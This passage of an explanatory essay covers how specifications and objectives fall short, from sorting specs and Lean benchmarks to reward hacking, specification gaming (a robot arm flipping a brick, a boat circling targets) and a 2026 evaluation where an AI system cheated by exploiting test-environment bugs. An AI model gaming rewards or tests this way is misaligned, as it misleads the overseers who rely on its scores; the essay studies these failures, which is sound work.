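| accepting a program | some wrong programs pass | some right programs fail |

Most program specifications contain both kinds of theory. A *precondition* states what the program may assume about its input, and a *postcondition* states what must be true of its output. A program passes if it meets the postcondition for every input that meets the precondition. A wrong program can therefore pass if the postcondition is too weak or the precondition is too strong. For example, if the precondition rules out parcels of equal weight, a program that crashes on equal weights can pass. In the Echo Machine, the assumptions about rounds were too weak, which only left the engineers without a proof, whereas assumptions that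 were too strong could have let them prove a faulty machine correct.

### Sorting a list

A sorting program receives a list of whole numbers and should return the same numbers in increasing order. The obvious requirement is that no number in the output is larger than the next one. But a program that always returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no numbers in the wrong order.

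To see what further requirements achieve, we can take the input [1, 1, 2] and consider only outputs of at most three numbers, each 0, 1 or 2. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 such lists.

| Requirement added | Outputs left | An unintended one |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 | [2, 0] |
| the output is in order | 20 | [ ] |
| it has the same length as the input | 10 | [0, 0, 0] |
| it has the same set of elements as the input | 2 | [1, 2, 2] |
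| each element occurs as often as in the input | 1 | none |

The last requirement determines the output for every list of integers. The smallest number must come first, as many times as it occurs in the input, then the next smallest, and so on. This requirement also makes the previous two requirements redundant.

Someone who tested the specification only on lists without repeats would not have noticed that the last requirement was missing. If all n numbers in the input are different, only one list of length n is in order and has the same set of elements. If the input has k different numbers, each must occur at least once in the output, but the remaining places can be divided among them in any way, so C(n − 1, k − 1) outputs pass. For a list of ten numbers with five different values, 126 outputs pass and only one is right. A test of the blocks theory on two blocks missed the circles for a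 similar reason.

Even the complete specification leaves choices open when the list contains records instead of numbers. Suppose a program sorts parcels by weight, and two of them weigh five kilograms. The specification accepts them in either order. Often this doesn't matter, but someone who has first sorted the parcels by name may expect parcels of equal weight to stay in that order. Programmers call a sort that does this *stable*. To require one, the author has to add that if two parcels weigh the same, the one that came first in the input also comes first in the output.

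These requirements concern only the input and the output, so a program that tries every possible order of the list until it finds the right one would satisfy them all. A list of 20 numbers has about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion orders per second the program could take 77 years. A program could also send a copy of the list to a stranger and still meet the requirements. To exclude such programs, an author needs terms for running time and messages.

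Some specifications constrain only the output a program returns if it finishes, so a program that runs forever satisfies them.

### Requirements that hold because nothing happens

Logicians call a sentence *vacuously* true when it is true only because there is nothing for it to apply to. Hardware engineers often want a circuit to satisfy "every request is eventually followed by a grant". If no request ever occurs, perhaps because a designer connected a wire wrongly, the circuit satisfies this sentence vacuously.

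Engineers check such sentences with a *model checker*, a program that examines every possible run of a design. If the sentence is false, the model checker usually produces a violating run for the engineers to study. If the sentence is true, most model checkers report only that it is true, so the engineers have no reason to look further.

Ilan Beer and colleagues, who verified hardware at IBM, reported in 1997 that typically 20% of formulas were trivially valid in the first verification runs of a new design. They said that trivial validity always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification, or the description of the circuit's environment. The figure summarises their experience rather than the results of a controlled study, but it suggests that trivially valid formulas were common in professional work.

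Their test checks each part of the formula for vacuity. A formula is vacuous in one of its parts, for a given system, if replacing that part with any other formula would not change whether the whole is true. There are infinitely many possible replacements, but when the part occurs only once, checking a single replacement is enough.

1. The model checker confirms that every request is eventually followed by a grant.
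2. The engineer replaces "a grant" with something that is never true. The new sentence is the strictest of all the possible replacements, so if it holds, all the others hold too.
3. The model checker tests the new sentence, which can be true only if there are no requests.
4. If it is true, the original sentence held vacuously. If it is false, the model checker produces a run that contains a request. In the original system a grant follows that request, so the engineer can look at an example of the circuit doing its job.

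One can also replace "a request" with something that is always true. The new sentence means that, from any moment on, a grant will eventually come. If it holds, the circuit keeps issuing grants whether or not anyone requests them. This may be what the engineer wanted, or it may be another fault. The falsity-tests for ontologies, which look for axioms that never apply to anything, use the same idea.

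A vacuity check cannot find every weakness in a specification. A circuit that grants each request after ten years satisfies "every request is eventually granted", because "eventually" sets no time limit. The check would not flag this circuit, because requests do occur and the circuit grants them. It would also find nothing wrong with a sorting program that returns [1, 2, 2] for [1, 1, 2], since each requirement the program meets excludes some outputs.

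### Specifications written by language models

Programmers now ask language models to write specifications as well as programs and proofs. If one model writes all three, a weak specification makes the program easier to write and the proof easier to find. Researchers therefore evaluate model-written specifications by comparing them with references that people wrote or checked. Two benchmarks from 2025 do this in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker.

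*VERINA* (Ye, Yan et al., 2025) contains 189 programming tasks, each with an English description, a reference specification and tests. It calls a generated specification *sound*, or not too weak, if every program that satisfies it also satisfies the reference, and *complete*, or not too strong, if every program that satisfies the reference also satisfies it. If the reference captures the author's intent, soundness corresponds to a precision of 1 and completeness to a coverage of 1.

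Write P and Q for the reference precondition and postcondition, and Q̂ for the generated postcondition. Then Q̂ is sound if, for every input x and output y,

P(x) ∧ Q̂(x, y) → Q(x, y),

and complete if

P(x) ∧ Q(x, y) → Q̂(x, y).

Preconditions work the opposite way from postconditions: they are unsound when too strong and incomplete when too weak. One task is to remove the element at position k, counting from 0, from a list of n elements. The right precondition is k < n. The precondition k < n − 1 is unsound, because a program that cannot remove the last element would pass. The precondition k < n + 1 is incomplete, because it requires the program to remove an element at position n, which does not exist.

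To decide whether a generated specification is sound and complete, Ye and colleagues first have a prover based on a language model try to prove it. If the prover finds no proof, they test the specification on correct and incorrect pairs of inputs and outputs. Half of the tasks have at least five correct pairs and at least 12 incorrect ones. For sorting, the input [1, 1, 2] with the output [1, 2, 2] would be a good incorrect pair, because a specification that accepts it is too weak. If a specification passes the tests but has no proof, they conclude only that it "might" be sound or complete.

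When the benchmark appeared, the best general-purpose language model, OpenAI's o3, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks but a sound and complete specification for only 52.3%. It proved the reference code correct for 4.9% of them. Showing models the reference specification helped them write code, but showing them the reference code did little to improve their specifications and sometimes made them worse. This may be because code includes details of one solution that a specification should leave open.

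Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *CLEVER* to be stricter than earlier benchmarks, in which a program that always returns zero could satisfy some automatically generated specifications. They wrote reference specifications by hand for 161 Python exercises, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work. A language model is given the English description of each exercise and must write its own specification, then prove it equivalent to the hidden reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. In 2025, no language model completed more than one of the tasks.

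In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) repeated the test with three AI agents that could search Lean's libraries and read its error messages. The agents were based on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5.

| Step completed | Best result in 2025 | Best result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| specification proved equivalent to the reference | 3 of 161 | 67 of 161 |
| program proved to satisfy the reference | 14 of 161 | 105 of 161 |
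| both | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 |

The agents also had at least an hour for each attempt, while the 2025 systems had ten minutes, so better language models don't explain all of the gain. Proofs on VERINA had also improved. In an earlier experiment, Sosso and colleagues excluded six tasks with errors, and the best agent proved the reference code correct for 159 of the other 183.

### Errors in the reference specifications

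The agents failed to match so many of CLEVER's references mainly because those references were wrong. Sosso and colleagues found faults in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators reviewed each finding and accepted them all. The Claude-based agent gave the main verdicts, but the other two agents together flagged 77 of the 81 tasks that had a faulty reference or a faulty helper definition. Another group had earlier tested the specifications on sample inputs and found only 18 to be defective.

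One of the faulty specifications appears in the paper that introduced CLEVER, as an example of good practice. The task is to answer "yes" exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most w. The reference consists of four conditions:

- if the answer is "yes", the list reads the same in both directions;
- if the answer is "yes", the sum is at most w;
- if the list does not read the same in both directions, the answer is "no";
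- if the sum is more than w, the answer is "no".

A program that always answers "no" satisfies all four conditions. The last two restate the first two, so they exclude no further programs, and none of the four requires a "yes" when the list passes both tests. Thakur and colleagues avoided the simple formulation "yes if and only if" because a language model could copy it into the program, but their replacement kept only the "only if" part.

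Like the third requirement for sorting, another reference does not specify how often each element must occur, so a program that drops duplicates passes.

Of the 80 faulty references, 48 contain mistakes in the use of Lean. Fifteen of these mix up "and" and "if … then". One such specification *requires* the input to consist of letters when it should only assume this. No program can control its own input, so none can satisfy the specification. In another 12, missing brackets group the parts of a formula wrongly. The faulty references also include 21 that misstate the task. For example, one describes decryption instead of encryption, and another specifies the smallest prime number instead of the largest.

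The agents produced proofs despite many of these faults. When the Claude agent wrote programs for the 81 flawed tasks, it reported a fault in 44 of the references but proved a program correct for 34 others. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks whose faults made the specification too weak, but on only 21 of the other 64. This comparison is rough, because Sosso and colleagues inferred from the type of each fault whether it weakened the specification. Still, the difference is to be expected, because a program has to supply only one model, and weakening a specification adds models, which makes it easier to satisfy. A successful proof is therefore poor evidence that the specification is right.

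Comparing two specifications revealed more faults, but this method also has limits. For 13 tasks, the reference was sound, but the agent had read the English description in a different but equally reasonable way. In one, the reference accepts the output elements in any order, while the agent required them in input order. For each of 105 unmatched tasks, the agent also wrote several specifications to cover all the reasonable readings, but only 15 of its 290 attempts were equivalent to the reference. These failures lower the agent's benchmark score, although the English text did not specify which reading the reference used.

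Equivalence can also be vacuous. Let P(f, x) mean that program f behaves as one specification requires on input x, and let Q(f, x) mean the same for the other specification. CLEVER asks for a proof of

∀f (∀x P(f, x) ↔ ∀x Q(f, x)).

Suppose each specification has at least one input for which no output is acceptable. Then no program satisfies either specification, and the two count as equivalent because neither has a model. The Claude agent proved two such equivalences. Sosso and colleagues suggest requiring the specifications to agree on each input separately, or requiring a program that satisfies both. Such a program would show that the specifications have a model, but two specifications with the same mistake would still pass. In three cases, an agent reproduced the reference specification's mistake in its own specification, and the equivalence proof succeeded.

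The Claude agent judged that it had written a valid specification for 159 of the 161 tasks (98.8%), but it proved only 67 equivalent to the reference. The researchers inspected its work and found its reasoning reliable, although the CLEVER team confirmed only the agent's verdicts on the reference specifications. The true number of valid specifications is probably well above 67, because so many references were faulty, but nobody has measured it independently.

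### Theorems that answer a different question

Mathematicians use Lean to check proofs. When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's definitions and rules. The statement may still not mean what the mathematician intended, and familiar symbols can mislead. In Lean, subtracting a natural number from a smaller one gives 0, so 2 − 3 + 3 is 3, and division of natural numbers rounds down. Four of the faulty references in CLEVER have errors of this kind.

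Misunderstood statements were common in a large experiment with informal proofs. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than a thousand problems posed by Paul Erdős. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent based on Google's Gemini all 700 problems that the website listed as open in December 2025. The agent wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical English and checked them itself. It kept 212 answers as possibly correct, and mathematicians reached a definite verdict on 200 of them.

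| Verdict | Answers | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|---|
| fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 | 25% |
| correct, and an answer to the intended question | 13 | 6.5% |

Of the 63 technically correct answers, 50 solved a problem that Erdős had not meant to pose. Nine of the other 13 solved problems that already had solutions in the literature, and the remaining four seemed to be new.

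Most of the misunderstandings came from technical terms with more than one accepted meaning. The website explains which meanings it uses, but the researchers had not given these explanations to the agent. In other cases, the website or Erdős had left out a condition or copied a problem wrongly, which often made the problem trivial.

Selection partly explains the high share of misread problems. If a problem has been open for decades, the intended version is likely to be hard, while an accidental variant may be easy. An agent that attempts 700 problems will therefore solve a disproportionate number of the accidental variants, much as the programming agents succeeded more often with weakened specifications.

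Formal proofs would have settled some of the graders' other difficulties. On one problem, four of five mathematicians accepted the agent's answer, and the fifth rejected it because the agent justified a step only by citing "standard comparison theorems". They still disagreed after discussing it. Lean would have required a proof of that step. But Feng and colleagues point out that formal verification does not help with misstated problems, since an expert still has to judge whether the formal statement captures the intended one.

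### A missing condition in problem 75

Erdős's problem 75 is about colouring graphs. A graph consists of points, called vertices, some of which are joined by edges. Its *chromatic number* is the smallest number of colours needed to colour its vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour. An *independent set* is a set of vertices with no edges between them, so all its members can have the same colour.

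The problem on the website was whether there is a graph with chromatic number ℵ₁, the smallest uncountable size, in which every finite part has a large independent set. More exactly, for every ε > 0 and all large enough n, any n vertices must include an independent set of more than n^(1−ε) vertices. A stronger version requires an independent set of at least some fixed fraction of n. Such a graph would need uncountably many colours, even though many vertices in every finite part could share one.

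The Gemini agent used a theorem from 2020 to solve the problem as listed. A different AI system at Google solved the stronger version, except for one invalid step. The researchers repaired that step by assuming the continuum hypothesis (that there are exactly ℵ₁ real numbers).

The second proof builds a graph from an ordered set D. Its vertices are the pairs (x, y) of members of D with x before y, and its edges join each (x, y) to each (y, z). The proof finds a large independent set among any n vertices by tossing a coin for each member of D that occurs in them and keeping the pairs (x, y) where x lands heads and y lands tails. Each pair has a 1/4 chance of being kept, so the average number kept is n/4, and at least one outcome of the tosses keeps n/4 or more. No edge joins two kept pairs, because if (x, y) and (y, z) were both kept, y would have landed both tails and heads.

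The number of colours the graph needs depends on the size of D. In the proof, D has as many members as a set of size ℵ₁ has subsets, which makes the chromatic number exactly ℵ₁. A set always has more subsets than members, so D has more than ℵ₁ members. The graph has as many vertices as D has members, so it also has more than ℵ₁ vertices.

Erdős had meant to ask about a graph with only ℵ₁ vertices, and the proof does not work for that question. If D had only ℵ₁ members, the lemma that limits the number of colours would show, under the continuum hypothesis, that countably many colours are enough.

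The website had accurately copied the problem from a 1995 paper in which Erdős left out the condition. The condition appears in a 1982 paper by Erdős, András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi and in another of Erdős's 1995 papers. Feng and colleagues learned of the omission only when they consulted outside experts. Lean could have certified a proof of the listed version without revealing that a condition was missing.

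## What the gap means for specifying objectives

A simulated robot arm was meant to earn points for lifting a toy brick, but it learned to earn them by turning the brick upside down. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017) wanted the arm to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that bring more *reward*, a number calculated with a formula the designers write.

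The arm learned nothing from a reward for the finished stack alone, because random movements almost never produce one. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps: 0.125 for reaching the brick and 0.25 for grasping it, compared with 1 for the finished stack. The brick counted as grasped when it was at least 3 cm above the table, "which is only possible if the arm is holding the brick". In one version, however, they measured the height at the wrong point on the brick, which Krakovna's *Specification gaming* gives as the bottom face. The arm flipped the brick so that this face was on top, and collected the reward without picking the brick up.

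The same post (DeepMind, 2020) describes the reward as if it grew with height. A co-author later explained that the reward was a fixed amount, so the arm would have earned no extra reward for the harder task of placing the brick upside down on top of the other one.

This was a missing axiom, like the one whose absence let two blocks stand on each other. The program received the position and orientation of both bricks, so the designers could have required the top face to be above the bottom face, as Krakovna suggests. In another version, the arm grasped the brick correctly but never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Each part of that formula measured the right thing, but the parts were combined wrongly. Popov and colleagues fixed such problems as they found them, and their finished arms stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000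 trials.

### What optimisation adds

An *objective* gives every possible outcome a score. An ordinary specification is the simplest case, with one score for passing and one for failing. An optimising program searches for the outcome with the highest score. If that outcome is unintended, a better search is more likely to find it.

Suppose 1% of the outcomes a specification allows are unintended, so its precision is 99%, and every unintended outcome scores higher than every intended one. A program tries outcomes at random and keeps the one with the highest score.

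| Outcomes tried | Chance that the program ends with an unintended one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 500 | 99% |

If the unintended outcomes all scored lower than the rest, searching would help. Trying just two outcomes would reduce the chance of ending up with an unintended one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. So the ranking of the unintended outcomes matters, and precision does not measure it. The score works like the rules that select preferred models, except that the program then brings about the highest-scoring outcome it finds.

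### When a proxy is safe to optimise

Designers usually optimise a *proxy*, a score they can calculate, because they cannot write down the *true reward*, which would rank outcomes exactly as they want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when improving the proxy could make the true reward worse. They compare *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. These functions are *hackable* if there are policies π and π′ with

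J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true reward of 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts both the attic and the bedroom isn't hackable, because leaving out one room of equal value can create or break a tie between two sets of rooms but can't reverse their order.

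Ignoring differences in value is also safe only when the differences are small enough. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that counts each as 1 never ranks a less valuable combination of rooms above a more valuable one. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, above the kitchen alone.

These safe proxies stop being safe if the robot can act at random. Take the proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom. If the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic, its average proxy score and true value are both 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, its proxy score is 0 but its true value is 1, so the proxy ranks the two policies in the wrong order. Skalse and colleagues proved that when every policy is available, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically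 or one of them gives every policy the same value.

The result holds because a policy's average reward is a sum, over every situation and action, of the reward for that action multiplied by how often the policy takes it there. If we plot each policy as a point whose coordinates are these frequencies, each reward function rises steadily in one direction. Policies that randomize fill in the space between those that don't. Unless two reward functions rise in exactly the same direction, or one is constant, moving in some direction increases one and decreases the other. A small step in that direction from a point in the middle of the space gives the required pair of policies.

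The theorem shows that a bad change of policy exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their definition conservative. They also prove that considering only policies that score well on the proxy does not remove the problem, although for any finite list of policies some non-trivial safe pair of reward functions exists. As evidence of how often the harm occurs, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues in which optimising a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

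*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) uses a less strict definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the base policy. For example, when people do the cleaning, houses with clean attics may tend to be cleaner overall. Suppose the true reward is the number of clean rooms, and people usually clean two. If a robot optimised for the attic cleans only the attic, the true reward falls from 2 to 1.

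Under this definition, a guarantee is possible. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a method for correcting a proxy and proves that the best policy for the corrected proxy does at least as well as a reference policy. That is a useful minimum, but a robot could meet it and still fall far short of what its designers want.

### Attributes that the objective leaves out

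A proxy that designers lack the vocabulary for is a special case. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L attributes of the world and a robot whose objective includes only some of them. The person always prefers more of each attribute, but all of them draw on the same limited resources.

One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Space and attention are limited, so the squares of the four numbers cannot add up to more than 100. Well-being is hard to measure, so the objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. Suppose that none of the four can fall below 0 and that the system starts with a lot of diversity and well-being.

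| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy score rises throughout, while the true value rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Someone who checked the system only early on would have concluded that the proxy worked.

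The zeros are a general result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the objective omits is at its lowest possible value there. If such an attribute were higher, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes.

How much harm this does depends on how low the attributes can fall. A further theorem gives a necessary and sufficient condition for unlimited harm. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. If that holds, and some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough, the robot eventually takes the world below any given level of value. The theorem assumes that the robot never stops optimising and that every attribute competes for resources. If preserving an attribute takes no resources, that attribute may come to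 no harm.

If the robot could keep all the unmentioned attributes constant, any gain in its objective would be a real gain. But designers would have to tell it to protect attributes they haven't mentioned, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

They also consider a person who regularly changes the objective. This doesn't help without further assumptions, because the robot might do great damage for a tiny gain before the person can react. They therefore assume that the robot never wastes resources and that it changes the world slowly. The person then puts into the objective the attributes with the greatest *sensitivity*, which are those that add the most value for the resources they use. In the example, an attribute with value s has sensitivity 1/(2s). At the start, the sensitivity is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for the other two attributes, so the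 original objective is the right one. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the robot, because total value has reached its maximum of 20.

For this to work, the person has to know all four values, including well-being, which was left out because it was hard to measure. The robot must also not interfere when the person changes its objective.

### Several objectives that fit the same evidence

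Designers who cannot write down an objective can let a program infer one from examples of good behaviour or from people's choices between two outcomes. The evidence may fit several objectives equally well, just as several structures may satisfy one theory. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out which objectives still fit the evidence when the program has unlimited data.

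They describe a source of evidence as a function f from reward functions to data. If the true reward is R*, the program observes f(R*) and may settle on any R′ with f(R′) = f(R*). Let g be whatever the designer wants to compute, such as the best policy. The ambiguity is harmless if

f(R′) = f(R*) implies g(R′) = g(R*).

For example, a designer cannot tell from evidence about the best behaviour whether the true reward contains a *potential-shaping* term. Let Φ assign a number to each state s. The term adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the system moves from s to s′, where γ is the factor by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. The terms for successive moves cancel, so n steps change the total by only γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). The best policies stay the same, so a designer who wants only a good policy need not know Φ. Bonuses for progress are safe in this form for the same reason. Krakovna describes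 a boat-racing program whose designers gave a different kind of bonus, for hitting targets along the track. The boat went round in circles hitting the same targets.

Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Suppose a robot arm stacks one block on another, and the tower falls half the time. The true reward is 1 if the tower stands and 0 if it falls, so the average reward for stacking is 0.5. A reward of 0 for standing and 1 for falling gives the same average. No amount of evidence that depends only on each action's average reward, as demonstrations of good behaviour do, can distinguish the two rewards.

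A new gripper then makes the tower stand 90% of the time, so stacking is worth 0.9 under the true reward and 0.1 under the other. A reward of −10 for standing and 11 for falling also fits the original evidence, but with the new gripper it makes stacking worth −7.9. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward learned from this kind of evidence can give any value to an action whose effects have changed.

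Comparisons between outcomes avoid this problem, because a person can say that a standing tower is better than a fallen one. People's occasional mistakes even help if they make them more often when two outcomes are closer in value, because the error rate then shows how large the difference is. But comparisons give no information about anything that cannot happen in the original environment. For example, if simulated blocks never break, people's choices cannot show how bad a broken block would be.

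These results assume that the program has the right model of the people it learns from. A program may assume that demonstrations are perfect or that people err according to a particular formula. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations rarely fit either assumption and leave the consequences to later work.

### When the world-model changes

An objective can also lose its meaning after the designers have finished specifying it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) considers agents that plan with a model of their environment and have goals defined in terms of that model. If an agent replaces the model with a better one, its goal may be undefined in the new terms. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis* and argues that agents need a well-defined procedure for resolving it.

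Suppose a robot's goal is to have as many blocks on the table as possible. In its first world-model, blocks are basic objects that never break. The robot then adopts a world-model that describes small pieces of matter and the forces between them, with no predicate Block. It could define a block as a connected piece of wood, or as a wooden cube with sides of 5 cm. The two definitions agree in every arrangement the first world-model could describe. But a block sawn in half counts as two blocks under the first definition and none under the second, so a robot using the first definition can raise its score by sawing blocks in half.

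The reinterpretations that Putnam and Lewis discussed don't change any sentence's truth value, but here the choice of definition changes which outcome is best. The problem arises only if an agent's goal refers to objects in its world-model and the agent can replace that world-model. A goal that refers only to a sensor reading would survive the change, but the reading would then be a proxy and have all the problems of proxies.

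### Faults in scoring in 2026

Researchers who measure what AI systems can do also have to specify what counts as success. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do the task. METR counts it as cheating if the system exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. It detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public system it had tested in the same setup. The estimate depends mainly on how METR scores the attempts that involved cheating.

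| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counts as success | over 270 hours | none reported |

The first and last estimates use the same runs and differ by a factor of more than 23. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which can underestimate ability because a system that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly. Excluding the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR considers none of the figures robust and adds that prompts and the wording of instructions can affect how often a system cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

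Tests can also reject work that meets the intended standard. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real software projects, each with hidden tests. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 system did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited problems, and OpenAI's summary describes these faults as tests that reject correct solutions.

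In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test requires a function called get_annotation, but the problem description never mentions that name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the description. These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that its system often failed. That choice also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too weak, since weak tests make a problem easier to pass.

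Passing an unfair test can be evidence of something other than skill. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes, which suggests it had seen them in training.

OpenAI then recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. The best pass rate on its 731 public problems had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. An automated check, with a researcher making the final judgments, found 200 broken problems, and a separate review by engineers found 249. This time the audit found both tests that were too strict and tests that checked so little of the requested feature that an incomplete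 solution could pass. The two reviews differed on how often weak tests were the main fault, which was 9.4% of all the problems in the engineers' review and 4.1% in the automated check.

### Proving safety against a world-model

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose giving AI systems a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three components:

- a *world-model*, which describes how the system's actions affect its environment;
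- a *safety specification*, which states a property that the system should have;
- a *verifier*, which establishes that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world-model.

This reduces what the designers have to specify. The safety specification need not cover everything they want, and the world-model needs only the detail that the specification requires. The world-model should include every future effect of the system that is relevant to safety and, where feasible, allow too much rather than too little. It therefore works like a program's precondition, which is dangerous when it is too strong, while the safety specification works like a postcondition, which is dangerous when it is too weak.

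Suppose the specification requires that no block ever falls off the table. Blocks really slide up to 2 cm after an arm releases them, but the world-model allows up to 4 cm. The arm has to keep blocks further from the edge than necessary, but the guarantee still holds in reality. If the world-model allowed only 1 cm, the verifier could approve an arm that drops blocks. It could do the same if the world-model left out people bumping into the table. And even with a perfect world-model, the specification would permit the arm to put a block down on someone's hand.

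The definition also lets designers use several specifications, or a probability distribution over them, instead of committing to one. If the system has to satisfy all of them, each can exclude behaviour that the others allow, but none excludes a danger that nobody thought of. With a distribution, the guarantee depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If designers give 90% to a specification the system always satisfies and 10% to one it always violates, they can say the system is safe with probability 90%, but that figure comes from their own judgment.

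One objection is that the relevant effects are still hard to describe outside small, well-understood settings such as an arm and a table. For a system that talks to people or trades in markets, engineers would need a trustworthy world-model of human behaviour. A world-model learned from data might cover more, but *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world-model is safe to use. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or feedback, and may persist when the system updates itself. Optimisation makes this worse, because a planner that searches for high-scoring plans may favour those whose scores are inflated by the world-model's errors.

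Another objection is that specifications may improve more slowly than proofs. On the CLEVER exercises, AI agents soon completed most of the proofs, while about half of the human-written specifications turned out to be faulty.

Work on the world-model is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that build a simpler symbolic version of their world-model as they learn it, so a verifier can analyse it. It cites methods that measure the error in such simplifications and use learned world-models to improve a policy with a safety guarantee. This approach would let designers detect some mismatches between the world-model and the environment. The paper is mainly a research agenda, and it takes the intended specification as its starting point.

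### Treating the objective as evidence

In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed *inverse reward design*, which does not take the stated objective literally. The system assumes that its designers chose a score that works well in the situations they had in mind, and then asks which true objectives would have led them to choose it. For a possible true objective θ and a training environment M,

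P(score | θ, M) ∝ exp(β · V),

where V is the true value, according to θ, of what the system does in M when it optimises the stated score. The number β expresses how reliably designers choose good scores. Bayes' rule then turns these figures into probabilities for the different objectives.

Suppose a robot arm gets one point for each block it stacks, and all the blocks in training are wooden. The designers may care only about stacking, or they may also consider breaking a glass block as bad as losing 10 points. With no glass in training, the stated score works equally well in both cases, so it doesn't show which is true. If the arm later has to handle glass, it has reason to be careful.

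| Plan | Value if only stacking counts | Value if broken glass costs 10 | Average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| stack five blocks quickly and break one made of glass | 5 | −5 | 0 |
| stack three blocks slowly and break none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A system that follows the stated score chooses the quick plan. A system that averages over both possibilities chooses the slow plan if it gives more than a 20% chance to the designers caring about glass. A system that avoids the worst case chooses the slow plan however small that chance is, but it would also avoid many useful actions if its list of possible objectives included far-fetched ones.

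The method depends on which objectives are listed. If none of them mentions glass, the system cannot be uncertain about whether glass matters, and it chooses the quick plan. Designers therefore need terms to describe whatever might matter, though they no longer have to know how much each thing matters. They also have to supply the initial probabilities, since the evidence often cannot change them.

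The method also assumes that the stated score worked in training. This was false for the arm that flipped the brick, because its score produced flipped bricks in the environment the designers wrote it for. A system that assumed they had chosen a good score would treat this as evidence that they wanted flipped bricks. A lower β weakens this inference, but it also makes correct scores less informative.

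Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that a system cannot work out people's goals from their behaviour alone. Someone who stacks blocks neatly might want neat stacks and be good at making them, or might want scattered blocks and be as bad as possible at getting them. Both descriptions predict the same actions. They also argued that favouring simpler explanations does not reliably identify the right one, so a system has to start with some assumptions about how people's actions relate to their goals.

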